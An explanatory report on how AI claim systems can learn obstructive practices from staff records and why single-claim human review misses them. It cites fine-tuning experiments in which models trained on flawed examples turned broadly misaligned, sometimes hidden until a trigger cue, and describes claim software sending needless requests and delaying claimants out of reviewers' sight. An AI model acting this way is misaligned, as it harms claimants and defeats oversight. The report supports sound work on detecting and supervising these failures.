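# Detecting harmful practices that automated insurance claim systems learn from staff

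## How automated claim systems work and where people supervise them

An insurance claim is a request for payment under an insurance policy after a loss, an injury or medical treatment. Claims staff establish what happened, what the policy covers and how much the insurer owes. Insurers now use software for part of that work. A claim system is any software that scores, recommends, drafts, negotiates or decides on claims, from a simple statistical model to an AI agent. Developers often build these systems from records of how staff handled earlier claims. Such records are useful because experienced adjusters know things that no manual contains, but the software can also learn the staff's bad habits from them.

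### One claim, from notice to appeal

Suppose a pipe bursts and ruins a kitchen floor. The homeowner reports the claim by phone or through an app, and a chatbot may record the date, the cause and the policy number.

The next step is triage, in which a small, clear claim may go straight to payment, a complicated one to an experienced adjuster, and an odd one to the fraud team. A model can do the sorting by giving each new claim a score. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, has surveyed insurers about such uses, and a 2023 NAIC memo reports 44 home insurers with AI in claims triage. Triage can harm claimants even though it doesn't deny claims, because a claim in a slow queue may wait for weeks without any person having decided against it.

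The insurer then asks for photographs, a plumber's invoice and perhaps a formal proof of loss, the policyholder's own statement of the damage and its cost. Software can sort these papers, flag what seems to be missing and draft the next request. DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, quote one health insurer that had "claims information requests" on its AI roadmap for 2025.

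Assessment determines what the policy covers and what the repair should cost. In the home survey, 36 companies used AI to evaluate images of a loss. The insurer then pays in full, offers less, or denies the claim, and software may propose the amount and write the letter. Motor insurers used AI more than home insurers at this stage. *NAIC survey* (Hilton, 2023) reported that 50 motor insurers used AI for settlement amounts, nine for approvals and none for denials, while only two home insurers used it for settlement amounts. The motor figures come from a 2021 survey, so the zero for denials may not hold in 2026. *2021 Private Passenger Auto Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Analysis* (Gaffney, 2022) found that motor insurers tended to automate the assignment of claims to adjusters, but tended to have software suggest settlement amounts to a person.

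An adverse decision is a denial, a reduced payment, a delay, or closure of the file without payment. A homeowner who objects can ask the insurer to review the decision, and can later complain to the state regulator or sue. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. Some home insurers also reported using software to gauge the intensity of complaints.

### Scores, drafts and actions

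In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, gave state regulators working definitions that appear in the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). Predictive AI uses data to score, rank, classify or flag something, as in triage. Generative AI produces new content, such as a summary of a long claim file for an adjuster or a draft of the denial letter. Its output can sound confident when it is wrong. Developers can adapt a generative model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as an insurer's own letters. Agentic AI works through a series of steps toward a goal and uses tools along the way. For example, it may look up the policy, update the record, send the document request and move the claim to the next stage.

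For supervisors, the practical difference between these systems is what a person sees before something happens. A score appears as a number beside the file, but a summary often replaces the file, so an adjuster who relies on it may never learn what it left out. An agent may have written to the claimant twice before anybody looks. Imsirovic warned that one error by an agent can trigger others before a person can step in.

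He also said that agents remain mostly in early pilots, and that most of those he sees do low-stakes work such as answering common questions. This is an informed impression based largely on conversations with insurers, not a count. The type of software also doesn't determine how much is at stake. A simple predictive score that determines who waits can hurt more claimants than an agent that explains how to reset a password.

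### Prior authorization and utilization review

Health insurers make many of their decisions before there is a bill to pay. In utilization review, an insurer decides whether to pay for care that a patient's doctor recommends. It may do this before treatment (prior authorization), during treatment, when it decides whether the patient still needs it (concurrent review), or after the care has ended. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) describes AI tools at all of these points. Many of them check a request against the insurer's criteria and generate a recommendation and the correspondence.

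In the burst pipe claim, the loss has already happened, and the dispute is about what caused it, whether the policy covers it and how much to pay. Motor claims add the question of who was at fault. In injury claims, the claimant is often someone the insurer's customer hurt, and the amount depends heavily on judgement and bargaining, which leaves plenty of room for low offers. Prior authorization depends on medical need, and the answer is usually yes or no. A delay takes up a homeowner's time and money, but it can prevent a patient from getting treatment at all.

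Who must review the decision also differs. Many health plans are legally required to have a medical professional review every denial, though Mello and colleagues report growing concern that these reviews are not thorough. They also cite a study of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, in which nearly 82% of appeals against prior authorization denials succeeded at least in part. Only a small fraction of patients appeal, and those who do may have stronger cases, so this figure is not the error rate for all denials. It does suggest that a good many denials would be overturned if someone reviewed them again.

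An inventory of "claims" software can miss the tools used for utilization review and prior authorization. The draft questionnaire that the NAIC is piloting with 12 states lists these two functions together in one row and claims adjudication in another. AI use in prior authorization is also spreading beyond private plans. A pilot in traditional Medicare began in six states in January 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Health Care Coverage Is Now Decided by AI*.

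### How many insurers use AI

The most often quoted figures on AI in insurance come from the NAIC's surveys, and the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats them. They show that 88% of motor insurers, 70% of home insurers, 58% of life insurers and 92% of health insurers use AI, plan to use it or plan to explore it, in any part of the business, including marketing. The survey reports appeared between December 2022 and May 2025, and the surveys defined AI differently. The motor and home surveys left out generalized linear models, a standard family of regression models, while the life and health surveys counted them (Humphreys, 2025, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*). Ranking the four types of insurer by these figures therefore means little.

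Some of the answers separate current use from plans. According to Hilton, 135 of 193 motor insurers used AI in claims and another 20 were building models. In the health survey, which had answers due in January 2025, 78 of 93 insurers (84%) used AI somewhere in their operations, three planned to, five were exploring it and seven were doing none of these. The health insurers answered as follows for each area:

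| Area of work (93 health insurers) | In production | Expected within a year | Expected later | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims adjudication | 31 | 10 | 9 | 43 |
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 28 | 31 |
| Utilization, severity and quality management | 42 | 10 | 8 | 33 |

Among the insurers, 33% had AI systems in production for claims adjudication, 19% for prior authorization and 45% for utilization management. Mello and colleagues write that 44%, 37% and 56% used AI for these tasks, but those shares match the counts only if they include companies that expected to start within a year.

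DeFrain and colleagues state in their summary that 12% of companies use AI to deny prior authorizations. But that figure represents nine of the 76 insurers in the individual market, and it includes companies that were only planning or exploring such use. Four had a system in production. For approvals, 52 insurers were using, planning or exploring AI, and 29 of them had a system in production.

Regulators also asked the health insurers how much their algorithms decide, using three categories. Under "automation", no person intervenes; under "augmentation", the model suggests an answer and a person decides; under "support", the model supplies information without suggesting an answer. Of 84 companies, 54 reported an automated share of zero. These answers are self-reported, and a model whose suggestions staff always accept would still count as augmentation.

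### What obstruction looks like

An obstructive practice is a way of handling claims that makes it harder to obtain what the policy owes. Regulators had a list of such practices long before AI reached claims departments. It stands in the NAIC's *Unfair Claims Settlement Practices Act* (1997), a model law for states to copy, and most states have adopted at least portions of it, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Unfair Claim Settlement Practices Act* (2025). The list includes:

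- failing to acknowledge a claimant's communications with reasonable promptness;
- causing delay by demanding a formal proof of loss and then further verification that repeats what is in it;
- finishing an investigation and then failing to accept or deny cover within a reasonable time;
- refusing to pay without a reasonable investigation;
- offering substantially less than claimants go on to recover in court, so that they must sue for what the policy owes;
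- denying a claim, or offering a compromise, without a prompt and accurate explanation.

Several of these acts are hard to recognise in a single instance. An adjuster may have a good reason to ask for a second invoice, and a first offer can be too low by honest mistake. The model law therefore treats an act on the list as an improper practice only if the insurer commits it flagrantly and in conscious disregard of the law, or so often that it indicates a general business practice. Showing a general business practice doesn't require proof of intent, but someone has to count how often the insurer commits the act.

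A learned obstructive pattern is an obstructive practice that a claim system repeats because it learned from staff work or feedback that contained it. For example, adjusters might have asked for a second set of photographs on every water claim above a certain sum, and some homeowners might have given up on their claims. The files for those claims would show a request, no reply and a closure without payment. A system that learned from those files could keep sending the request, even if nobody had told it to discourage anyone.

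### The reviewer and the supervisor

A reviewer checks a system's recommendation on a single claim, while a supervisor is the person or team responsible for how the system behaves over all claims. The two jobs are easy to confuse because insurers tend to answer questions about either with the phrase "human in the loop". The phrase means that a person must approve a system's output before it takes effect, so it describes reviewers. Imsirovic told the regulators that this was the most consistent answer insurers gave him about governance, and that he had seen little documentation to support it. Under the stricter test he proposed, the reviewer must have enough information, time and authority to question a result, and the company must be able to show a case in which a person changed the result or stopped the process. Even then, a reviewer may favor the system's answer and give too little weight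 to evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias.

Supervisors work mostly with aggregate figures, such as the denial rate, the days to payment, the number of document requests per claim and the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers change). They can also order checks that no reviewer could arrange alone. One is independent re-adjudication, in which people decide a sample of claims again from the original file without seeing the first decision or the system's recommendation. Another is the seeded test claim, an invented claim with a known correct outcome that the supervisor places in the workflow to test the system or its reviewers.

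A person can check every denial and still miss harmful practices in other claims. For example, an invented insurer, Example Mutual, receives 100,000 claims a year and denies 8,000, each of which a person must approve. That makes 32 denials a day over 250 working days, which a modest team could read with some care. The other 92,000 claims get no such check, although they too can involve delays, repeated requests and reduced payments. If the system adds a needless document request to one in twenty of these claims, it affects 4,600 claimants a year. The people who approve denials see none of those requests, and a reviewer who did come across one would see only a single polite letter.

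Supervisors can see from a chart that document requests per claim have risen by 5%, but someone has to read the claim files to find out whether any of the requests were necessary.

The people supervising a claim system have to judge from the files and figures that reach them whether it has learned an obstructive practice from staff. Seeing that the system denies or delays many claims is not enough. They also have to tell obstruction from careful handling and connect it with what the system learned, or they may correct the wrong thing. They may miss a practice that was normal in the department because it still looks normal when the software repeats it. Mello and colleagues warn that tools built on insurers' past decisions can entrench old errors by treating historical denials as correct. They also write that there is still little concrete evidence of how well or badly AI tools work in insurance.

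## Tracing what the system learned from staff

An obstructive practice can pass from staff into a claim system in several ways. Developers may train a model to predict past decisions, fine-tune it on adjusters' letters, or feed reviewers' later choices back into training. Software may also look up old files or playbooks while it handles a new claim, which involves no training. A system can also become obstructive in ways no adjuster practised if it is given a target such as a lower average payout. A second request for photographs on water claims could come from any of these sources, and the remedy depends on which, because retraining the model won't stop a request that comes from a playbook.

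### Past decisions as labels

To train a predictive model, developers give it many closed claims. Each claim has a file, x, which holds what the software can read: the cause of loss, the sum claimed, the region and the policy terms. Each also has a label, y, which records what staff did, for instance y = 1 if they denied the claim and y = 0 if they paid it. What the insurer owed depends on the correct decision, z, which the claims database does not record.

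Training adjusts the model until its predictions fit the labels as closely as possible. Take all claims with the same file x, and suppose staff denied a share p of them. If the model gives these claims a denial probability q, its average error under log loss, a standard measure, is

L(q) = −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

The slope of this function is (q − p) / [q(1 − q)], which is zero only where q = p. The model therefore does best by outputting p, the probability P(y = 1 | x) that staff would deny such a claim. The calculation does not include P(z = 1 | x), the probability that denial is correct.

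Simple arithmetic shows how far apart the two can be. Let c be the share of these claims that staff ought to deny, and a the share of the remaining claims that they deny wrongly. If staff also deny every claim they ought to deny, then

P(y = 1 | x) = c + a(1 − c)

With c at 10% and a at 20%, the model learns a denial rate of 28%. More data makes that figure more precise but no more correct. The usual accuracy test doesn't expose the problem either, because developers run it on closed claims held back from training, which the same staff decided. If a vendor reports 95% agreement with experienced adjusters, that figure measures how closely the model imitates them.

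The method can still be useful. If adjusters err rarely and in no particular direction, a model that follows the majority may be more consistent than any one of them. Problems arise when many adjusters make the same error.

How often a system repeats a habit shared by staff depends on how it turns probabilities into actions. Suppose staff sent a needless second document request in 60% of large water claims. A well-trained model estimates the probability at 0.6. If the software always picks the most likely action, it sends the request in 100% of these claims, even though the model estimated the staff's behaviour perfectly.

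The same rule removes habits that only a minority followed. If staff sent the request in 40% of 1,000 storm claims, the system sends it in none. Staff sent 1,000 requests across the two kinds of claim, and the system also sends 1,000, all to water claimants. The average per claim is therefore unchanged, and a supervisor has to look at each kind of claim separately to see that water claimants are worse off.

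Appeals can correct some labels, but only for claims that somebody appeals. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 claims in a year, 50 of those claimants appeal and 40 win. Developers can then correct 40 labels, but the other 960 claims stay in the database as valid denials. Abandoned claims cause the same problem because their files look like those of claims without merit. Supervisors can't tell from the training data how many of these labels are wrong, but they can estimate the number by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of the claims again.

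### Letters, notes and calls

A language model, the kind of generative AI that writes text, learns by predicting the next word from the words before it. When developers fine-tune it on adjusters' letters, the next word serves as the label y, so the model learns what staff would have written, even where they should have written something else.

Text can show habits that no database field records. A letter may ask for "any further documentation" without naming a document, or an adjuster may tell a caller that claims like theirs rarely succeed. A search for denial codes would find neither. Notes also contain the reasons staff gave for their actions. If adjusters habitually wrote "awaiting documents" on files they had just left alone, a model could reproduce both the delay and the excuse, and the file would look fine to a reviewer.

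### Reviewers' choices as new training data

After launch, developers may assume the system was right when a reviewer accepts its recommendation and treat each override as a correction. This works only if reviewers actually judge the recommendations. A reviewer may accept one after checking the file and agreeing, or may click quickly because of automation bias or a full queue, and the database stores both in the same way.

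In the water claims example, the system now recommends the second request in all 1,000 claims, and reviewers strike it out in 100. The request therefore appears in 90% of the new training data, up from 60% when staff decided alone, and the disagreement in the files has shrunk from 40% to 10%. If developers retrain the system on these claims and it picks the most common action, it will again recommend the request every time. Reviewers would have to strike out more than half of the requests to change that.

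The system can also learn obstruction from overrides. If a reviewer regularly lowers its offers, those corrections can train it to pay less, and an override rate that looks healthy doesn't show whether reviewers are raising or lowering offers.

### Old files, playbooks and targets

Many language-model systems search a library of documents before they answer. In a claims department, the library may hold past claims and the playbook adjusters follow for each kind of loss. The software gives the model the passages it finds along with the new claim. If six of the ten most similar files contain a second request for photographs, the model may well draft one too.

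Here the harmful practice is in the library, and the model itself may be sound. This route is therefore the easiest to trace, provided the system logs what it retrieved. Someone can remove the suspect passage, rerun the claim and see whether the request disappears. But a change to the playbook can also alter thousands of decisions overnight, without a new model version to alert anyone.

A system can also learn harmful practices from the targets it is given. Suppose developers reward a system for low payouts and let it learn by trial and error. If some homeowners give up after a second request, sending one lowers the average payout, and training reinforces the practice. A target for fast closure can have the same effect, since an abandoned claim closes quickly. Targets for staff matter too, because adjusters who earn bonuses for low payments write the files that the next system learns from.

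An insurer can also turn a prediction into a target. *Protecting Policyholders as AI Is Developed for Insurance Claims Handling* (Gilinsky and Marlow, 2024) recounts press reports that UnitedHealth used an algorithm's predicted discharge dates for rehabilitation patients as targets. Gilinsky and Marlow are lawyers who represent policyholders, and the claim remains an allegation over which UnitedHealth has faced a lawsuit.

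### Colossus

Long before language models, insurers calibrated software on their own settlements. One example is Colossus, a program that values injury claims. *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012) reports that a state-owned Australian insurer commissioned it in 1988 to reduce claims payments, and that many of the largest American insurers later used it. Romano had been the top Colossus expert at Allstate, a large motor and home insurer, before he joined the Consumer Federation of America.

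In an agreement attached to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), regulators described how Allstate used the program. An adjuster entered the injury, treatment and prognosis. About 10,000 rules converted these into severity points, and a curve converted the points into a dollar range for general damages, the part of a claim that covers pain and suffering. Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate "tuned" the curve to recent settlements in each of 119 regions.

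The choice of settlements therefore affected what the insurer offered later claimants. Tuning aimed for a payment rate (the sum the insurer paid divided by the sum Colossus recommended) close to 1.00. Suppose Colossus recommended $10,000 for each of ten similar injuries. Nine settled for that amount, and a jury awarded $40,000 for the tenth. With all ten claims, the payment rate is 1.30 and the curve should rise. If the insurer leaves out the verdict, the rate is 1.00 and the curve stays the same.

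Four lead states began examining Allstate in 2009. They found no institutional underpayment and no evidence of improprieties in any particular selection of claims or tuning, but concluded that managers needed to oversee the selection more closely. Automotive Fleet reported that Allstate had not tuned the software uniformly across its regions, and PropertyCasualty360 (2010) quoted a New York insurance official who called the program a "black box to regulators". Allstate admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to put $10 million into a fund for training examiners.

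The examiners went through more than a million pages and data on nearly two million claims but reviewed no individual claim files, which limited what they could detect. A payment rate of 1.00 means that the software agrees with the insurer's own settlements, and the rate would still be 1.00 if both were too low. The regulators made no finding about the payment of any particular claim.

Romano and Hunter's allegations go much further. They argue that insurers can depress offers by leaving jury verdicts and high settlements out of the tuning sample, or by lowering the whole curve by a chosen percentage. They quote an internal Allstate memo whose author wrote that the company had tuned Colossus about 20% below its regions' averages. They also cite sales material from the vendor, Computer Sciences Corporation, that advertised average savings of 19.8%. The evidence comes from *Hensley v. Computer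 Sciences Corporation*, a class action that was settled in 2009. The settlement doesn't prove the allegations, and the regulators also had documents from the case. The memo is strong evidence that Allstate lowered the tuning, but it doesn't establish how long that lasted or whether the earlier averages were fair.

Under the 2010 agreement, Allstate excluded several kinds of claim from tuning, including those it closed without payment and those in which it paid the policy limit or more. Staff could also remove a settlement far from the Colossus value, but only if factors outside the software had significantly influenced the payment. Head office had to recheck at least 10% of these removals. Some exclusions remove low payments and others remove high ones, so the list alone doesn't reveal a bias.

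Improving the rules for the next round of tuning does not undo the effects of earlier rounds. The Consumer Federation of America (2014) argued that tuning is cumulative and that only a fresh installation with new benchmarks would remove old distortions. The same concern applies to any system that retrains on settlements its own recommendations influenced.

Adjusters also resisted the software's valuations. Romano and Hunter quote a paper by a rival vendor, ISO, which claimed that savings from Colossus fell from about 20% to between 1% and 7% as adjusters learned which answers produced the figure they needed. ISO's product logged every attempt so that supervisors could stop this. A supervisor looking for underpayment could use the same log to find claims in which experienced staff thought the software's value was too low.

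Colossus is a precedent for deliberate tuning on selected data, because managers and vendors chose the settlements and set the curve. Neither the regulators nor Romano and Hunter documented software that learned an obstructive practice from staff without anyone intending it. The allegations against health insurers that Gilinsky and Marlow review are about how companies used algorithms, not what the algorithms had learned.

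### Experiments with flawed examples

Experiments with language models provide more direct evidence on learning, although the researchers used code, advice and strings of numbers instead of claims files.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code that the users hadn't asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about factual questions and dangerous medical advice among the results. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct.

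Bad advice can have the same effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and personal finance. GPT-4o also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer to each question. The researchers fine-tuned separate models on each kind of answer and tested them with 44 other prompts. Unlike the models trained on correct answers, those trained on wrong answers promoted harmful or illegal acts. One trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank. Subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones.

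Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, by rewarding inaccurate answers instead of showing it examples, and again found misalignment in many of the fields they tried. An insurer would reward savings or speed, not inaccuracy, so the result is only loosely relevant to payout targets. But it shows that training a model on a single score can change its behavior beyond the task being scored.

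Turner and colleagues (2025) extended the work with data sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. The effect is not always strong. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes mixing each of these sets half and half with ordinary chat and fine-tuning two smaller models on each mixture. Only one of the six resulting models showed significant misalignment, at a rate of 18%, and it had been trained on the financial advice.

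Mixing in good examples may hide a fault without removing it, which matters for insurers because their files contain far more good work than bad. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were poisonous, all of them for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. In a second experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code data, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time.

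Wang and colleagues had reported that about 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code, but Dubiński and colleagues still found it after 10,000 good examples when their prompts contained cues from the code. The two results are consistent if the later training mainly changed how the model behaved on ordinary questions. This suggests testing a claim system with realistic files, house templates and the insurer's own instructions, since general questions may not reveal what the model learned from water claims.

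Text written by people may not have the same effect as text written by a model. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the upvoted ones caused some too. Part of the damage may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, so a developer who wants to show that bad letters caused the misalignment needs a comparison model trained on good ones.

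There is also no known safe share of bad files. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) notes that developers lack empirical guidance on how much incorrect data a model can tolerate. Individual examples also differ in their effect. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), researchers removed 20% of the bad examples, and misalignment fell by 5 percentage points or rose by 10, depending on which examples they removed. Deleting suspect files may therefore make misalignment worse.

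These experiments apply only partly to claims work. The safest inference is that a model repeats the flawed behaviour in its examples, which follows from how training works. The experiments don't show whether a model that has learned to send needless requests would also start to mislead claimants about deadlines or cover, though that is a reasonable question to test. Their tests checked mostly for malice, illegal suggestions and harmful advice, so a polite letter asking for another invoice would pass.

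### When one model trains another

Developers sometimes train a new model on text that an older model wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a trait can pass between models through data that seems unrelated to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When they then ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes answers cats.

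Nief and colleagues repeated the procedure with 10,000 examples per data set and found the effect fragile. In one test, a student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers, up from 8.9% before training. This fell to 12.9% when the researchers removed the standard instruction that had accompanied every training example. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, and it vanished when they retrained the whole model. They could not examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

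These experiments used language models, so an insurer can learn little from them about notes that human adjusters wrote. They matter if a vendor trains a new claim system on letters or summaries from an old one. The risk is probably greatest when both systems share the same underlying model, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports the most consistent effects in that case. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also pick up related traits. It is unknown whether a habit as specific as demanding extra documents could pass on this way. A supervisor should at least know whether a machine wrote any of the training text, because deleting the letters that contain needless requests might not be enough to keep the new system from learning the habit.

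### Records that make the routes traceable

Much of this evidence is easy to keep at the time but hard to reconstruct later. In *From Colossus to ChatGPT*, Jacobs, a lawyer writing for insurers, advises them to record model versions, training data, updates and overrides, and to secure access to vendors' documentation by contract. Romano and Hunter want insurers to save every Colossus valuation with all its revisions, so that regulators can see whether someone told an adjuster to change the inputs. They also want regulators to check staff appraisals for rewards tied to lower payouts. The 2010 agreement required Allstate to archive each tuning report in a read-only format and document its reasons whenever it declined a software update.

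| Route | Records to collect | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Past decisions as labels | A frozen copy of the training claims, the definition of each label, the list of excluded claims with reasons, appeal results, and the rule that turns scores into actions | Staff habits by kind of claim and office; abandoned claims labelled as valid closures |
| Fine-tuning on text | The letters, notes and transcripts used, their dates and departments, and whether a person or a model wrote them | Vague requests, discouraging remarks, stock excuses for delay |
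| Reviewer feedback | The recommendation, the reviewer's change and reason, the time spent, and which choices entered retraining | Quick acceptances; overrides that mostly lower payments |
| Retrieved files and playbooks | Every passage retrieved for each claim, and dated versions of the library and instructions | A practice that starts when a document changes |
| Targets | The measure used in training, vendor performance terms, and bonus rules for staff and managers | Rewards for low payouts or fast closure with no check on correctness |

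Policyholders' lawyers have reason to ask for the same material. Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling* includes one law firm's advice to seek AI training data in coverage disputes.

Supervisors also need a record of how staff handled each kind of claim before the system arrived, including how often they asked for documents, how long they took and what they offered. If adjusters sent a second request for documents in 60% of large water claims and the system sends one in all of them, past decisions are the likely source. If adjusters hardly ever sent one, supervisors should look first at the playbook, the targets and any data the vendor brought from elsewhere.

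## Judging what a review of single claims can catch

Reviewing claims one at a time works well for finding a wrong sum or an overlooked invoice, but badly for finding a learned obstructive pattern, because most of the evidence for a pattern is in other claim files.

### One letter and a thousand letters

A reviewer at Example Mutual, the invented insurer with 100,000 claims a year, opens one of the large water claims with a second request for photographs. The first photographs are a little dark and don't show the skirting board. A careful adjuster might well want more, so the reviewer approves the request, which is reasonable on the evidence in the file.

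Now suppose the system sends the same request for new photographs to 1,000 claimants with valid claims, and the photographs hardly ever change the payment. If one claimant in twenty gives up, 950 people wait longer for their money and 50 never get it. A reviewer looking at a single file can judge only whether a reasonable adjuster could have sent the letter, and all 1,000 letters would pass that test. The reviewer can't tell from one file how often the photographs made a difference, and so can't judge whether the insurer needed them.

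Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) write in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that algorithmic harms are usually "individually small and collectively large". They use the example of an invented lender whose AI agent proposes steps such as freezing an account. A reviewer sees about 300 proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. The agent guesses account holders' sex from their names, and at equal risk it proposes adverse action about 6 percentage points more often for those it takes to be women. Each proposal could pass as a judgement about risk, and the difference appears only in the whole log. The data are synthetic and the researchers planted the bias, so the example shows where to look for such evidence but not how common the problem is.

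Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They call the work of reviewers real-time oversight and the work of supervisors systemic oversight, and they note that some signals "emerge only at aggregate levels". An insurer that employs only reviewers has nobody in a position to see those signals.

### Claims that never reach a reviewer

If only denials trigger a review, other adverse decisions pass without one.

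While a claim is delayed, there is no decision for anyone to approve. Its status is "awaiting documents", and it looks much the same on day 60 as on day 10. The database records a low offer as a payment, so if a claimant accepts $7,500 for a repair that costs $10,000, the file closes as a paid claim. An abandoned claim closes when the deadline for a reply passes, and the closing code records that the claimant didn't reply but not the letter that came before. At Example Mutual, none of the 1,000 photograph requests ends in a denial.

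Supervisors can add triggers that send a reviewer any claim that stays open beyond a set time, any offer well below the repair estimate and any closure that follows an unanswered request. These triggers depend on accurate data. If the same system writes both the estimate and the offer, a low offer may match a low estimate and so not trigger a review.

### Summaries written by the system under review

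A reviewer with ten minutes and a 200-page file will probably read the system's summary instead of the whole file. Suppose a policy covers sudden bursts but excludes slow leaks, and a plumber's report says that a joint failed suddenly but also mentions some old corrosion. If the summary includes the corrosion and leaves out the sudden failure, a denial will look right. A reviewer who agrees with the denial has checked it only against the system's own summary of the evidence.

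Gaube and colleagues list three conditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information must be available, the overseer must notice it, and the overseer must interpret it correctly. A summary that omits relevant information fails to meet the first condition, and the reviewer can't make up for that by being careful. If summaries omit the decisive document in 30% of wrongly denied claims, someone who reads only summaries can catch at most 70% of those errors. A reviewer who would catch 80% of the errors with the full evidence would catch 56% with the summaries alone.

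A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review caught a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent and felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks. In claims work, a reviewer running a generic check might confirm that the clause cited in a denial letter exists without checking whether it applies to the claim.

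### Reviewers with the same habits

Reviewers who used to be adjusters may have spent years sending second requests for photographs. They have the evidence and notice the request, but consider it normal.

A second reviewer from the same team may add little. Two reviewers who each recognise 5% of the needless requests together catch nearly 10% if they judge independently, but only 5% if both learned from the same supervisor and recognise the same requests.

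Working with the system can strengthen the habit. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that people can take on an AI system's bias, although warnings about its errors reduce the effect. Reviewers may also defer to the software most when it is too harsh. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts revised marks that the researchers had deliberately set wrong. When a mark was too harsh, the error left after revision was 22% larger if the experts believed an AI had given the mark. When a mark was too lenient, that belief made no clear difference. The study tested grading, not claims handling, but a wrong adverse decision on a claim is also an error on the harsh side.

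### More output for the same reviewers

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the limit on human review as an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time a proper review takes, and C is the time reviewers have available. At Example Mutual, reviewing 8,000 denials at 15 minutes each takes 2,000 hours. Suppose the reviewers have exactly 2,000 hours, and the insurer also asks them to approve reduced offers and document requests, which brings the total to 40,000 outputs. They can either spend three minutes on each output or review one in five properly.

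Naito also separates the errors an institution sees from those it doesn't. If a share p of V outputs is wrong and reviewers detect a share d of the errors, they find Vpd errors and miss Vp(1 − d). For example, if 5% of outputs are wrong and a proper review catches 60% of errors, reviewers who properly check all of 8,000 outputs find 240 of the 400 errors and miss 160. With 40,000 outputs there are 2,000 errors, and reviewers who properly check only one output in five detect 12% of them. They again find 240, so a manager who counts only the errors found would see no change, but they now miss 1,760.

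The evidence for this comes from outside insurance. Naito cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application when they are promoted. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less often valid. He calls his inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis and applies it to institutions that anyone can flood with submissions, not to settings such as a hospital that controls its own caseload.

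An insurer partly controls its review load. Storms and policy sales largely determine how many claims arrive, but the insurer decides how many letters and recommendations its software produces for each claim. It can therefore slow the software to the pace of its reviewers, which a patent office cannot do with applicants. Hiring more reviewers also helps for a while. By Naito's formula, doubling their number postpones the shortage by 2.6 years if the review load grows 30% a year.

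The shortage may not be obvious when it comes. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) describes how approval continues as a formality once decisions arrive faster than people can verify them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in long before any particular failure. A growing number of reviews can hide the shortage. *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail*, an opinion piece from Insurance Thought Leadership, gives the example of an invented insurer that goes from 1,000 decisions a week to 5,000 and cuts its sample from 10% to 5%. Its reviewers then read 250 decisions a week instead of 100, but the number nobody reads rises from 900 to 4,750.

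### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who rarely objects may be unable to see the problem, or may see something odd and let it pass. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose signal detection theory as a way to tell these apart. Psychologists use the theory to study decisions that rest on uncertain evidence. It has four outcomes:

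| | Reviewer objects | Reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty recommendation | Hit | Miss |
| Sound recommendation | False alarm | Correct rejection |

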